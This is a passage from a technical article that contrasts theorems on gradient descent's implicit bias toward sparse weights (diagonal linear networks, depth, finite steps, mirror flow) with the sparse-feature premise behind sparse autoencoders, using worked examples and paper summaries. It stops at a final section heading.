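# Sparsity of Learned Parameters versus Sparsity of Feature Activations

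## What each kind of sparsity counts

Theorems show that gradient descent, the standard way to train a neural network, produces a predictor with few nonzero weights in certain models. Sparse autoencoders, a main tool for interpreting trained networks, rely on the premise that each input activates only a few of the many features a network represents. Does any known result about training imply that premise, or do the two claims have little in common besides the word "sparse"?

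A neural network turns an input into an output through a series of layers, and its weights are the numbers that training adjusts. In the simplest kind of layer, each neuron takes a weighted sum of the entries of its input x, adds a constant (its bias) and passes the result, the pre-activation, through a fixed function. A common choice is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which leaves positive numbers alone and replaces negative ones with zero. A layer of n neurons then computes

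h(x) = ReLU(Wx + b),

where row j of the matrix W holds the weights into neuron j. The n entries of h(x) are the layer's activations. Once training is over, W is the same for every input, and h(x) is not.

*Sparsity in Deep Learning* (Hoefler, Alistarh and colleagues, 2021), a survey that draws on more than 300 papers, describes training as a loop. A loss function measures how far the network's outputs are from the correct ones, averaged over the training examples. The algorithm computes the gradient of that loss with respect to each weight, moves the weights a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats. Stochastic gradient descent estimates the gradient from a few examples at a time.

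Large networks often have more weights than the data can determine. Hoefler and colleagues cite networks that can memorise random patterns, and others in which 5% of the parameters suffice to predict the remaining 95%. Many settings of the weights therefore fit the training data equally well, and the training algorithm ends at one of them. Implicit bias is the algorithm's tendency to reach one kind of solution among these without a penalty that favours it. Take a linear predictor with two weights and a single training example, x = (2, 1) with target 2. Every pair with 2w₁ + w₂ = 2 fits it perfectly, including (1, 0), (0, 2) and (0.8, 0.4). Plain gradient descent from (0, 0) can only move along the line through (0, 0) and (2, 1), so it stops at (0.8, 0.4), which has no zeros. A procedure that went to (1, 0) instead would have a sparse implicit bias. The L0 of a vector, written ‖·‖₀, is the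 number of its nonzero entries: 1 for (1, 0) and 2 for (0.8, 0.4). Its L1 is the sum of their absolute values, here 1 and 1.2, and often stands in for L0 because an optimiser can lower it gradually. The standard model in theorems about sparse implicit bias is the diagonal linear network, a linear predictor in which every coefficient is a product, or a difference of products, of trained parameters.

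The word "feature" is harder to define. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) consider three working definitions: any function of the input, a property that humans understand, or a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron. They write with the third in mind but do not commit to it. They claim that a network represents a feature as a direction in the space of activation vectors. If two features are present with strengths z₁ and z₂, the activation vector contains z₁d₁ + z₂d₂, where d₁ and d₂ are their directions. A direction along one coordinate axis corresponds to a single neuron, but features can have other directions too. If the directions need not be orthogonal, a layer can represent more features than it has dimensions, which Elhage and colleagues call superposition.

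A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a model that researchers train on the recorded activations of a finished network. Its encoder turns an activation vector h into a code z, a longer vector that gives the strength of each feature in a dictionary. Its decoder reconstructs the original as h ≈ b + Σᵢ zᵢdᵢ, a weighted sum of the dictionary's directions plus a constant. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) applied SAEs to a layer of 512 neurons in a small language model. Their dictionaries had from 512 to 131,072 directions, and they studied one with 4,096 most closely. SAEs are trained to reconstruct activations accurately from few active entries. In the variant that Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) describe in *Sparse Transformer*, the encoder keeps the K largest entries and sets the rest to zero. The SAE therefore imposes some of the code's sparsity, but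 the method is based on the premise that the network's own features are active only a few at a time.

### The counts on one table

Suppose four inputs, A to D, pass through a layer of six neurons. In the table, each row is an input, each column is a neuron, and each cell is the neuron's activation on that input. The numbers are invented.

| Input | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 | Neuron 4 | Neuron 5 | Neuron 6 |
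|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 0.4 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 1.2 | 0 | 0.6 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0 | 0 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.8 | 0 | 0 |

If every weight of neurons 5 and 6 is zero, their columns contain only zeros for every input, and an engineer could delete both neurons without changing any output. Column 1 contains zeros for B, C and D only because neuron 1's pre-activation is negative on those inputs. Neuron 1 has nonzero weights and may fire on a fifth input.

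Engineers who want to speed networks up have long kept these cases apart. Hoefler and colleagues distinguish model sparsity, whose pattern does not change from one input to the next, from ephemeral sparsity, which arises during the calculation for one example and matters only for that example. Similarly, *SparCE* (2017), a proposal for processor hardware, contrasts the static sparsity of weights with the dynamic sparsity of layer outputs. In its example, a pruned image classifier, between 18% and 85% of the weights in a layer are zero, and the hardware can know which before any input arrives. (*SparCE* uses "features" for layer outputs, which are neuron activations in the terms used here and not features in an SAE's sense.)

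A single zero weight does not show up in the table. If neuron 1 has 1,000 inputs and 990 of its weights are zero, its column still contains numbers. A column can be removed only when all the weights into its neuron, or all the weights out of it, are zero. A layer in which every neuron keeps exactly one incoming and one outgoing weight has extreme weight sparsity but no fewer neurons, so weight sparsity and the removal of whole neurons need separate names.

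An empty column in recorded data does not prove that a neuron's weights are zero, since a neuron with a strongly negative bias might stay silent on A to D and fire later. *Supervised Training of Siamese Spiking Neural Networks with Earth Mover's Distance* (2022) studies networks whose neurons communicate in pulses, and defines the sparsity index for an input x as the fraction of hidden-layer neurons that do not fire on x. About 15% of the neurons fire on any one example, and the subset changes from example to example. The paper distinguishes this kind of sparsity from having permanently inactive neurons, which could be pruned.

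To define the five counts exactly, let θ be the list of all p parameters, wⱼ the weights into neuron j, vⱼ the weights out of it, and z(x) the m-entry code that a dictionary assigns to the activations on input x. The neuron count excludes biases.

| Count | In symbols | Same zeros for every input? |
|---|---|---|
| Weight sparsity | ‖θ‖₀ / p is small | Yes |
| Neuron count | Number of neurons j with wⱼ ≠ 0 and vⱼ ≠ 0 | Yes |
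| Neuron activation sparsity | ‖h(x)‖₀ / n is small for a typical x | No |
| Feature activation sparsity | ‖z(x)‖₀ is small compared with m for a typical x | No |
| Circuit sparsity | Few pairs (i, j) have a connection Vⱼᵢ ≠ 0 | Yes |

*The Lazy Neuron Phenomenon* (2022) uses the most direct measure of neuron activation sparsity, the percentage of nonzero entries in a layer's activations. In the invented table, 7 of 24 cells are nonzero, or 29%. Without the two dead columns, the figure is 7 of 16, or 44%. The percentage can therefore fall because the rows are emptier or because more columns are dead, and the SAE premise describes only the first.

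*Sparse Computations in Deep Learning Inference* (2025) separates zero activations inherent in the activation function from those that designers induce, for instance by adding an L1 penalty on the activations to the loss. If the initial weights are random and symmetric around zero, with no biases, each pre-activation is as likely to be negative as positive, so ReLU sets about half the activations to zero before training begins. An implicit bias toward neuron activation sparsity would have to produce more zeros than that without such a penalty.

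For feature activation sparsity, the table's columns represent directions in a dictionary instead of neurons, and there are usually many more of them. Sparsity can be defined by column or by row. Elhage and colleagues define it by column, calling a feature sparse if it "only rarely" occurs. In their synthetic data, this means that the feature is zero with a high probability S. *Superposition is not "just" neuron polysemanticity*, a forum post on terminology, defines sparsity by row, as having few features active at a time. The two definitions are linked because the average number of active features per input equals the sum, over all features, of the share of inputs on which each is active. In the invented table, the shares are ¼, ¼, ¼, 1, 0 and 0, which add up to 1.75, the average number of nonzero cells in a row.

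However, one can hold without the other. Column 4 is full even though every row is fairly empty. Conversely, in a dictionary of 131,072 features, each active on 1% of inputs, every feature is rare, but about 1,311 are active at once on average. That is more than twice the 512 dimensions of the layer that Bricken and colleagues studied. Korznikov and colleagues exclude this case by requiring the dictionary to be much larger than the dimension of the activation vector, and the number of active features to be much smaller than that dimension.

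### Connections between features

Circuit sparsity concerns the connections between the columns of one layer's table and the columns of the next, so it does not appear in the table itself. The most literal version is in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025), which studies transformers, the architecture behind current language models. Its nodes are individual neurons, attention channels, and points where a layer reads from or writes to the residual stream (the running vector to which each layer adds its output). An edge is a nonzero entry in a weight matrix. For example, a neuron that reads from one channel and writes to another forms a circuit with three nodes and two edges.

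When the columns are dictionary features, no single weight joins two of them, so one has to compute the connection. *Sparsely-connected Cross-layer Transcoders* does this with virtual weights, which combine the decoder of an upstream dictionary with the encoder of a downstream one. In simplified form, Vⱼᵢ is the dot product of the direction upstream feature i writes to and the direction downstream feature j reads from. Two unconstrained directions almost never have a dot product of exactly zero, so to call a circuit of virtual weights sparse, one must either choose a threshold or build a model in which most connections are absent.

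Leo Gao, an OpenAI researcher and first author of the paper on weight-sparse transformers, defines three kinds of sparsity in the forum post *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*. Activation sparsity means that "every feature activates only occasionally", circuit sparsity means that most features have no connection to most others, and weight sparsity means that most weights are zero. He adds that weight sparsity implies circuit sparsity if the model's neurons and residual channels are taken as its features, but he doesn't claim that it implies activation sparsity. Gao and colleagues set weight and activation sparsity separately in the models they trained. In the sparsest, about 1 weight in 1,000 was nonzero, and a further constraint left 1 activation in 4 nonzero. Gao also treats the two as separate guesses about a network's true features. He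 describes SAEs as a guess that these features activate rather sparsely, and the weight-sparse work as an additional constraint on how they interact.

Others also distinguish the two terms. Korznikov and colleagues call weight sparsity a different inductive bias (a preference designed into a model) from activation sparsity. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), lists feature-sparse and weight-sparse training as separate methods. These works all concern sparsity that someone imposes, while the theorems on implicit bias concern sparsity that arises without being imposed. A result about one is therefore not necessarily evidence about the other, even where both are measured by counting the same zeros.

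### From weights to features in two steps

The theorems are about the parameters θ, while the SAE premise is about the feature activations z(x). An argument from the theorems to the premise needs two steps, and it can fail at either one. The first step goes from θ to the neuron activations h(x), and the second goes from h(x) to the activations of features in a dictionary that is not the set of neurons.

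Sparse parameters do not guarantee sparse activations. A zero weight is zero for every input, but whether a ReLU neuron's activation is zero depends on the sign of wⱼ·x + bⱼ, and therefore on the data and the bias as much as on the weights. A bound on ‖θ‖₀ does not determine that sign. If the theorem is about a linear predictor, there is no ReLU, so the only zeros that vary from row to row are those already in the data.

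Even if h(x) has few nonzero entries on a typical input, z(x) may have many, because it describes the same vector along the dictionary's directions. If those directions are the neuron axes, the two counts agree, and Elhage and colleagues call the representation basis-aligned. They expect an activation function such as ReLU to encourage alignment but not guarantee it. If the directions are not the neuron axes, one active neuron may take several features to describe, and one active feature may spread over every neuron in the layer. When the dictionary has more directions than the layer has neurons, many codes rebuild the same vector, so h(x) alone does not determine z(x). Bricken and colleagues compare finding the code to inverting "a very rectangular matrix" and note that it is possible only because one looks for a sparse code. The method therefore assumes that feature activations are sparse.

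A neuron may not correspond to a single feature even without superposition. *Superposition is not "just" neuron polysemanticity* describes a network of four neurons trained to approximate the product of two numbers, x and y. A natural solution uses the squares of x + y and x − y, so each neuron responds to a mixture of the two inputs, although the problem has only two dimensions. The post acknowledges that one could equally call x + y and x − y the real features. Whether sparse neuron activations imply sparse feature activations therefore depends partly on which properties one calls features. Gao's condition for getting circuit sparsity from weight sparsity is that the neurons and channels are the features, which stipulates an answer to that question.

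Many SAEs read the residual stream rather than a layer of neurons. The stream's coordinate axes have no special status. Elhage and colleagues point out that one could apply an invertible linear map to such a representation, undo it in the weights that follow, and have an identical model with different axes. Counting zeros along those axes therefore means little. Gao and colleagues note that the residual stream is rarely exactly zero, and they measure its sparsity by kurtosis, which is high when a few entries are far larger than the rest. A theorem about the zeros of a ReLU layer would concern the neurons that write to the stream, so applying it to these SAEs would also require showing what it implies for the sum of everything written there.

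## Theorems that gradient descent finds sparse weights

The best-understood result of this kind concerns a predictor that is linear in its input but not in its trained parameters. It computes f(x) = β₁x₁ + … + β_d x_d, where each coefficient is βᵢ = uᵢ² − vᵢ² and training adjusts u and v. The model can represent the same functions as ordinary linear regression, so any difference in the solution it reaches comes from how training moves the parameters. In *Kernel and Rich Regimes in Overparametrized Models*, Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues (2020) calculated the solution that training reaches for every size of the starting weights.

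The model is a diagonal linear network with 2d hidden units. For each input xᵢ, one unit multiplies xᵢ by uᵢ in the first layer and again in the second, so it adds uᵢ²xᵢ to the output. A second unit does the same with vᵢ, but its contribution is subtracted. Using the same weight in both layers loses little, because two weights in a chain that start equal in magnitude stay equal in magnitude throughout training.

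### The derivation

The rows of X are the N training inputs, y contains the targets, and r = Xβ − y contains the errors. The loss is half the sum of the squared errors. Every entry of u and v starts at the same positive number α, so β starts at zero. Woodworth and colleagues study gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps.

Write gᵢ for the derivative of the loss with respect to βᵢ, which equals (Xᵀr)ᵢ. By the chain rule, the parameters move according to

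duᵢ/dt = −2gᵢuᵢ and dvᵢ/dt = 2gᵢvᵢ.

Each parameter changes in proportion to its own size, so it grows or shrinks exponentially. If Gᵢ stands for −4 times the integral of gᵢ over training, then uᵢ² = α²exp(Gᵢ) and vᵢ² = α²exp(−Gᵢ), which gives

βᵢ = 2α² sinh(Gᵢ).

In ordinary linear regression that starts from zero, a coefficient is proportional to its accumulated gradient. Here it is roughly exponential in the accumulated gradient, so a modestly larger Gᵢ produces a much larger βᵢ.

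The remaining question is which solution the flow reaches when many fit the data. The numbers Gᵢ are not free: G = Xᵀν, where ν has one entry for each training example. Inverting the formula for βᵢ gives arcsinh(βᵢ/2α²) = (Xᵀν)ᵢ. This has the form of a Lagrange condition. When a convex function Q has its minimum subject to Xβ = y, the gradient of Q at that point equals Xᵀν for some ν. Woodworth and colleagues therefore look for the function whose gradient is arcsinh(βᵢ/2α²), and integration gives

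Q_α(β) = α² Σᵢ q(βᵢ/α²), with q(t) = 2 − √(4 + t²) + t·arcsinh(t/2).

They prove that, for every positive α, if the flow ends at a β that fits the data exactly, this β minimises Q_α among all exact fits.

For small t, q(t) is close to t²/4. When α is large, the ratios βᵢ/α² are small and Q_α is nearly proportional to Σβᵢ², so training finds the solution with the smallest L2 norm (the square root of that sum). For large t, q(t) behaves like |t| log|t|, so Q_α/log(1/α²) approaches Σ|βᵢ|, the L1 norm, as α shrinks to zero. Woodworth and colleagues call this the rich limit. They call the large-α case the kernel regime, where a linear approximation of the network around its starting weights describes all of training.

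Woodworth and colleagues credit the limit for vanishing α to a 2017 paper on matrix factorisation by Gunasekar and colleagues. The full transition for the two-layer model dates from June 2019, when Woodworth, Golan and colleagues (2019) released a first version under the same title.

### One training example

Take a single training input, (1, 2), with target 2. Every β with β₁ + 2β₂ = 2 fits it. With one example ν is a single number s, so G = (s, 2s), and the fit requires

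sinh(s) + 2 sinh(2s) = 1/α².

Solving this for s gives the coefficients.

| Starting weight α | β₁ | β₂ | L1 norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very large | 0.400 | 0.800 | 1.200 |
| 1 | 0.394 | 0.803 | 1.197 |
| 0.1 | 0.097 | 0.952 | 1.048 |
| 0.01 | 0.010 | 0.995 | 1.005 |
| Limit α → 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

For α = 0.1 the solution is s ≈ 2.28. The second coefficient has twice the accumulated gradient of the first and ends up about ten times as large.

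For small α, β₁ is close to α and never reaches zero, so L0 is 2 in every row except the last. Any actual training run needs a threshold below which a coefficient counts as zero. The underlying parameter u₁ is larger still, at about 0.1 when α = 0.01 and β₁ is about 0.01.

The limit gives sparse parameters as well as sparse coefficients. Under gradient flow the product uᵢvᵢ stays at α², so as α shrinks, at least one member of each pair goes to zero, and both do where βᵢ = 0. Each hidden unit has one incoming and one outgoing weight, so it drops out of the network when they go to zero, which makes weight sparsity equivalent to a low neuron count in this architecture.

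Neither is activation sparsity. The activation of a hidden unit on input x is uᵢxᵢ. If u₁ and v₁ are zero, the units that take x₁ as input become dead columns, as in the table of invented activations. Units with nonzero weights are active on every input whose corresponding entry is nonzero.

How small α must be depends heavily on the data. If the input changes to (0.9, 1) and the target to 1, the L1 limit is again (0, 1), but the two coefficients now grow at similar rates, and α = 0.01 gives roughly (0.30, 0.73). Bringing β₁ down to 0.01 requires an α of about 10⁻¹⁰. Woodworth and colleagues prove more generally that an exponentially small α is enough to come close to the minimum L1 norm, whereas an α that grows only polynomially is enough for the minimum L2 norm. They also show that Q_α approximates the L1 norm for all unit vectors only if α is exponentially small. A tiny α also makes training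 start slowly, because the gradient vanishes at the saddle point u = v = 0. Woodworth and colleagues conclude that experiments in the true rich limit may be computationally infeasible.

Their experiments on ReLU networks suggest ordinary practice lies in between. They multiplied a standard initialisation by α and found that networks at α ≈ 1 were about to enter the kernel regime. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, a network with 5,000 hidden units had a test error of about 1.4% for α up to 2 and about 2.4% for α of 50 or more. These results support the existence of two regimes in nonlinear networks, but they don't show that either is sparse, because the experiments measured test error and did not count zero weights.

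### When a small L1 norm means few nonzero entries

The theorem's conclusion concerns the L1 norm, so a result about L0, the number of nonzero entries, needs a further argument, part of which is general. If the L1 minimiser is unique, it has at most N nonzero entries, where N is the number of training examples. If it had more, the corresponding columns of X would be linearly dependent, and one could shift those entries slightly in either direction without changing the fit. The L1 norm changes linearly under small shifts, so it would either fall in one direction or stay constant in both, and both cases contradict a unique minimum.

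The solution with the smallest L1 norm may not be unique. If the network's input is (1, 1), as when the same measurement is recorded twice, and the target is 2, then the solutions (2, 0), (1, 1) and (0, 2) all have an L1 norm of 2. The two coefficients start at the same value and receive identical gradients, so the flow ends at (1, 1), which is not sparse, however small α is.

Even a unique L1 minimiser need not be the sparsest solution. Suppose the two training examples are (1, 0, 0.4) and (0, 1, 0.4), both with target 1. The vector (0, 0, 2.5) fits them with one nonzero entry and has an L1 norm of 2.5. The vector (1, 1, 0) needs two nonzero entries, but its L1 norm is only 2, so gradient flow from a small start approaches it. If 0.4 becomes 0.6 in both examples, the one-entry solution becomes (0, 0, 1.67), which has the smaller L1 norm, so gradient flow approaches that solution instead.

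A standard condition from compressed sensing, the study of recovering sparse vectors from few measurements, separates these cases. Let S be a set of positions. Every vector whose nonzero entries all lie in S is the unique L1 minimiser for its own data exactly when each nonzero h with Xh = 0 satisfies

Σ_{i in S} |hᵢ| < Σ_{i not in S} |hᵢ|.

In the example, h is a multiple of (−0.4, −0.4, 1) and S contains only the third position, so the condition would require 1 < 0.8, which is false. With 0.6 in place of 0.4, it requires 1 < 1.2, which is true.

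Random data tend to satisfy such conditions if there are enough examples. Woodworth and colleagues consider Gaussian inputs whose targets come, up to a little noise, from a predictor with r nonzero coefficients out of d. The minimum-L1 solution then predicts well with on the order of r log d examples, while the minimum-L2 solution needs on the order of d. Near the minimum workable number of examples, α has to be extremely small, but with slightly more data a much larger α suffices. Training recovers a sparse rule here because the targets are assumed to come from one, so the theorem isn't evidence that most data have such a rule.

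### Depth and the order of learning

With D layers the coefficients become βᵢ = uᵢᴰ − vᵢᴰ. For D of 3 or more, Woodworth and colleagues find the same two limits, L2 for large α and L1 for vanishing α, but a much quicker approach to L1. The hyperbolic sine gives way to

βᵢ = αᴰ [(1 − Gᵢ)^(−D/(D−2)) − (1 + Gᵢ)^(−D/(D−2))],

where Gᵢ is again a combination of the training inputs, now with a different scaling. This function shoots up to infinity as Gᵢ approaches 1, so whichever coefficient gets there first leaves the others behind. For the near-tie with input (0.9, 1), three layers bring β₁ down to 0.01 at α ≈ 0.027. Two layers needed 10⁻¹⁰.

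The limit stays at L1 for gradient flow on the squared loss, even though an explicit penalty on the sum of squared parameters would, at depth D, amount to penalising Σ|βᵢ|^(2/D), which favours sparse solutions more strongly as D grows. Woodworth and colleagues note that the exponent 2/D does appear with the logistic loss, a common loss for classification. *Implicit Bias in Deep Linear Classification* (2020) explains that in classification, training for infinitely long reaches the rich bias even from an arbitrarily large initialisation, so the relevant question is how long training runs.

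Depth also affects the order in which coefficients grow. Gissin, Shalev-Shwartz and Daniely (2019), in *The Implicit Bias of Depth*, analysed a simplified model with nonnegative coefficients σᵢ = wᵢᴰ, Gaussian inputs and true coefficients σᵢ*. Up to the scaling of time, gradient flow gives

dσᵢ/dt = σᵢ^(2−2/D) (σᵢ* − σᵢ).

For D = 1 the first factor is 1 and all coefficients approach their targets at the same rate. For larger D that factor is tiny when σᵢ is tiny, so each coefficient stays near zero and then rises quickly, and those with large targets rise first. Gissin and colleagues call this incremental learning. Their definition requires that, at some moment, the coefficient with the larger target has nearly reached it while the one with the smaller target has barely moved. They bound the largest starting value for which this happens.

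For two targets that differ by 10%, the bounds limit how large the starting value can be if the larger coefficient is to get at least 90% of the way to its target while the smaller is at most 10% of the way to its own. A two-layer model must start below about 10⁻¹⁰ of the smaller target, while a three-layer model can start at 10⁻⁷ and possibly higher. In general, the starting value must be exponentially small at depth 2 but only polynomially small from depth 3. A similar depth-2 bound holds for gradient descent with finite steps.

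Their simplified model averages the loss over all possible inputs, so it has only one solution and cannot by itself show that gradient descent favors some solutions over others. On a small training set, the model may fit every example after only a few coefficients have grown. Training would then stop with the rest still near zero, leaving the weights approximately sparse.

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Flow Dynamics and Implicit Bias of Diagonal Linear Networks*, turned this picture into an exact description for infinitesimal starting weights. They multiply a fixed set of starting weights by a factor that shrinks to zero, and prove that gradient flow then passes through the same sequence of coefficient vectors as a simple algorithm:

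1. Start with all coefficients at zero and compute how strongly each input correlates with the remaining error.
2. Let each zero coefficient accumulate its correlation until one of them reaches a threshold, and free that one.
3. Refit the freed coefficients by least squares, without letting any of them change sign, and repeat until the data fit.

For the input (1, 2) with target 2, the initial correlations are 2 and 4. With equal thresholds, the second coefficient reaches its threshold first, the refit sets it to 1, and the algorithm stops at (0, 1).

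Zhao and colleagues show that the end point of training minimises an L1 norm in which each coefficient is weighted by its threshold. Their new result for deep networks is that, with three or more layers, the thresholds depend on the relative sizes of the starting parameters, even when all of them are vanishingly small. In a three-layer network, tripling the starting parameters of the first coefficient divides its threshold by three. In the example, this makes training end at (2, 0) instead of (0, 1). The two solutions are equally sparse, but the initialisation determines which input the predictor uses. Woodworth and colleagues had shown that such differences do not matter in the two-layer limit, and they assumed equal starting values in their theorem for deeper networks.

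The proof by Zhao and colleagues requires that an exact fit exists and that no two coefficients reach their thresholds at the same time. The second condition rules out the duplicated measurement above.

### Finite steps and noise

Real training takes steps of finite size. In *Implicit Bias of (Stochastic) Gradient Descent on Deep Linear Diagonal Networks*, Bartolomaeus and Rauhut (2026) prove that discrete gradient descent converges at any depth if an exact fit exists and the steps are small enough but bounded away from zero. The limit solves the same kind of minimisation problem as under gradient flow, but with a slightly altered starting point. The parameter that measures this alteration is at most proportional to the largest step size. They report that earlier work had covered discrete steps for two layers, and that the existing result for deeper networks needed exponentially small steps.

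The two-layer case shows where the alteration comes from. One step of size η multiplies uᵢ by 1 − 2ηgᵢ and vᵢ by 1 + 2ηgᵢ. Their product, which gradient flow keeps at α², therefore shrinks by the factor

1 − 4η²gᵢ².

As long as the steps are small enough to keep the weights positive, a finite step size acts like a smaller α and moves the solution toward the one with the minimum L1 norm. The effect is stronger for coefficients with larger gradients, which is why Bartolomaeus and Rauhut relate the limit to a weighted L1 norm.

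Stochastic gradient descent only estimates gᵢ. The squared estimate is, on average, at least the square of the true gradient, so at any given point a noisy step shrinks the product at least as much, on average, as a noiseless one. Bartolomaeus and Rauhut extend their analysis to stochastic gradient descent for the model with nonnegative coefficients, and prove that the training loss goes to zero with probability one. As the loss goes to zero, the gradients for every batch do too, and the product stops shrinking.

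With label noise (fresh random errors in the targets at every step), the gradients never shrink to zero. At a constant step size, the factor above therefore continues to apply, and uᵢvᵢ drifts toward zero whatever the initial α. This calculation suggests that label noise would move even a large initialisation toward the L1 end, but it does not prove convergence to an L1 minimiser. The theorem of Bartolomaeus and Rauhut does not apply, because no single β fits targets that keep changing. This analysis concerns only the coefficients β, and extending the effect of noise to the activations of ReLU networks requires a separate conjecture.

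### Sparse in which basis?

So far the sparse vector has been the list of weights on the individual inputs, because the network is diagonal in those inputs. With a different architecture, a different list is sparse. In a circular convolutional network, each layer slides a filter along the input and wraps around at the end. The Fourier transform rewrites a signal as a sum of waves, which turns convolution into multiplication at each frequency. A deep linear network with circular convolutions is therefore a diagonal network whose coordinates are frequencies.

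Woodworth and colleagues cite a 2018 result that gradient descent on linear convolutional networks of depth D is biased toward small values of a penalty on the predictor's frequency components, with exponent 2/D. Gissin and colleagues trained a three-layer version on a small data set and saw the amplitudes of individual frequencies grow at different rates, with the larger ones growing first.

A predictor with few nonzero Fourier coefficients can have many nonzero weights. For example, if a predictor's weights over 1,000 positions follow a cosine with five full periods, it has only two nonzero Fourier coefficients (one for the frequency and one for its mirror image), but 990 nonzero weights. Conversely, a predictor with a single nonzero weight has equal amplitude at every frequency. Whether gradient descent "finds sparse weights" in a network that computes such a predictor therefore depends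 on whether one counts weights or Fourier coefficients, and the architecture determines which count tends to be small.

In matrix factorisation, the predictor is a matrix W that training builds as a product of several matrices. The quantities that stay near zero are the singular values of W, the factors by which it stretches its principal directions, and W has low rank when few of them are nonzero. Gissin and colleagues show that, for a suitable start and targets from a symmetric matrix with no negative eigenvalues, the singular values obey the same equation as the coefficients σᵢ above. They also obtain the two-layer version of that equation for a network with squared activations, under a modified loss. Because the principal directions come from the data, the matrix factorisation result is the closest of the linear results to a learned dictionary. However, the few nonzero singular values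 describe a weight matrix, so they are the same for every input.

Woodworth and colleagues' proof of how the L1 end arises in such factorisations covers only measurement matrices that commute, and the general case was still a conjecture in 2020. They also found that width makes sparsity harder to reach, because with random starting weights, a wider factorisation needs a smaller initial W to get near the rich limit.

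### ReLU networks and the neuron count

For a two-layer ReLU network, f(x) = Σⱼ aⱼ ReLU(wⱼ·x), arguments for sparsity usually start from the size of the whole parameter vector. Multiplying wⱼ by a positive constant and dividing aⱼ by it leaves f unchanged, and the sum aⱼ² + ‖wⱼ‖² is smallest when its two terms are equal, where it equals 2|aⱼ|‖wⱼ‖. Minimising the sum of squared parameters is therefore the same as minimising the L1 norm of a list with one entry, |aⱼ|‖wⱼ‖, for each neuron, and a sparse list means few neurons. Woodworth and colleagues cite a proof that, for networks with a single input variable and biases, the smallest parameters that fit the data give a function that joins the data points with straight lines. They observed such functions when they trained networks of 10,000 neurons from small starting weights. Each neuron can supply one kink, so ReLU(x − 1), ReLU(x − 2) and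 ReLU(x − 3) are enough to build a function with kinks at 1, 2 and 3. All three neurons are active at x = 10, because the norm affects how many neurons the network uses but doesn't determine how many of them are active on a given input.

Jacobs and Montúfar (2026), in *Implicit Bias of Mirror Flow in Homogeneous Neural Networks*, bring the L1 mechanism into nonlinear networks of any depth. Their starting point is a change of viewpoint on the derivation above. Since arcsinh(βᵢ/2α²) equals the accumulated gradient, one can forget u and v and say that β follows the gradient after passing through the function arcsinh. Mirror flow applies a rule of this type directly to the weights θ of a network:

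d/dt arcsinh(θᵢ/√λ) = −∂(loss)/∂θᵢ.

The constant √λ plays the part of 2α². The rule comes from a function called the hyperbolic entropy, and other functions give other rules.

The theorem covers two-class classifiers trained with an exponential loss. The networks have no biases and use activations such as ReLU, so multiplying all the weights by c multiplies the output by a fixed power of c. The theorem assumes that at some point in training the network classifies every example correctly and the loss is below 1. The weights then grow without limit, but their direction converges to that of a point satisfying the first-order conditions for minimising ‖θ‖₁ while keeping every training example on the correct side by a margin of at least 1. This point may not be the global minimum.

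For two-layer networks, Jacobs and Montúfar rewrite the objective in terms of neuron sizes, where a neuron's size is |aⱼ| times a norm of wⱼ. Under the hyperbolic entropy, the objective is the sum of the square roots of the sizes. One neuron of size 4 then gives an objective of 2, while four neurons of size 1 give 4, so the objective is lower with fewer, larger neurons. Under ordinary gradient flow, the objective is the sum of the sizes, and both arrangements give 4. They also study a rule based on the third power of the weights, under which the single neuron gives 8 and the four neurons give 4, so the objective is lower with more, smaller neurons.

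They confirmed the pattern with student networks of 100 hidden neurons, trained on labels from a teacher network with three. The hyperbolic rule put most of the weight on a few neurons aligned with the teacher's, while the third-power rule left many neurons in use. In an image classifier, the hyperbolic rule let them remove more weights before accuracy fell.

This result concerns an algorithm chosen for its sparse bias, so it supports a weaker claim than the theorems in which plain gradient descent produces sparsity on its own. The sparsity can also take a very long time to appear. If λ is too large for the number of parameters n, their bound on the time to approach the L1 solution is exponential in n, and they recommend λ = 1/n² for this rule.

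| Result | What is sparse | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Woodworth and colleagues | Coefficients of a linear predictor | Squared loss, exact fit, α → 0, data that make L1 solutions sparse |
| Gissin and colleagues | Coefficients partway through training | Gaussian inputs, well-separated targets, small start |
| Zhao and colleagues | Coefficients, under a weighted L1 norm | Exact fit, infinitesimal start, no ties |
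| Bartolomaeus and Rauhut | Coefficients, under a weighted L1 norm | Exact fit, small start, bounded step sizes |
| Jacobs and Montúfar | Weights and neurons of a nonlinear network | Mirror flow, separable classes, no biases, long training |

None of these theorems is about the hidden activations on a single input. The result for nonlinear networks comes closest in wording, because Jacobs and Montúfar write of "fewer active neurons" and mention neuron activations in their abstract. But an active neuron in their theorem is one whose size is not zero, and the accompanying plots show weights. A student that has shrunk to three neurons might use all three on every image or a different one for each class, and the L1 norm of its weights would not distinguish these cases.

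## Where the premise of sparse features comes from

The premise behind SAEs has a separate history from the theorems on implicit bias, and it began with photographs. In 1996, Olshausen and Field, in *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code*, conjectured that natural images have "sparse structure", meaning that a few descriptors out of a large set are enough to represent any one image. They wrote an image patch x as a weighted sum of fixed patterns,

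x ≈ Dz,

where the columns of D are the patterns and z holds their weights for that patch. D is the same for every image and z is not. Sparse coding is the search for a D that lets z have few entries far from zero on each image.

Olshausen and Field looked for one by minimising the reconstruction error plus a penalty on z,

‖x − Dz‖² + λ Σᵢ C(zᵢ).

They tried three functions for C, including |zᵢ|, which makes the penalty an L1 norm, and got similar results with each. Their algorithm found the best z for each patch and periodically adjusted D by gradient descent. They trained 192 patterns on 16 × 16 pixel patches from ten landscape photographs. Most of the patterns became short edges with a particular position, width and angle, much like the stimuli that cells in the primary visual cortex respond to.

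The weights also became sparser. Under the same penalty, their kurtosis was 7 with random patterns and 20 with the learned ones. Olshausen and Field point out that the weights are peaked around zero even with random patterns, because the penalty pushes them there. Only the rise from 7 to 20 reflects a match between the patterns and the photographs. The sparse code of an SAE may likewise come from the data, the penalty or both.

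### When a sparse code is unique

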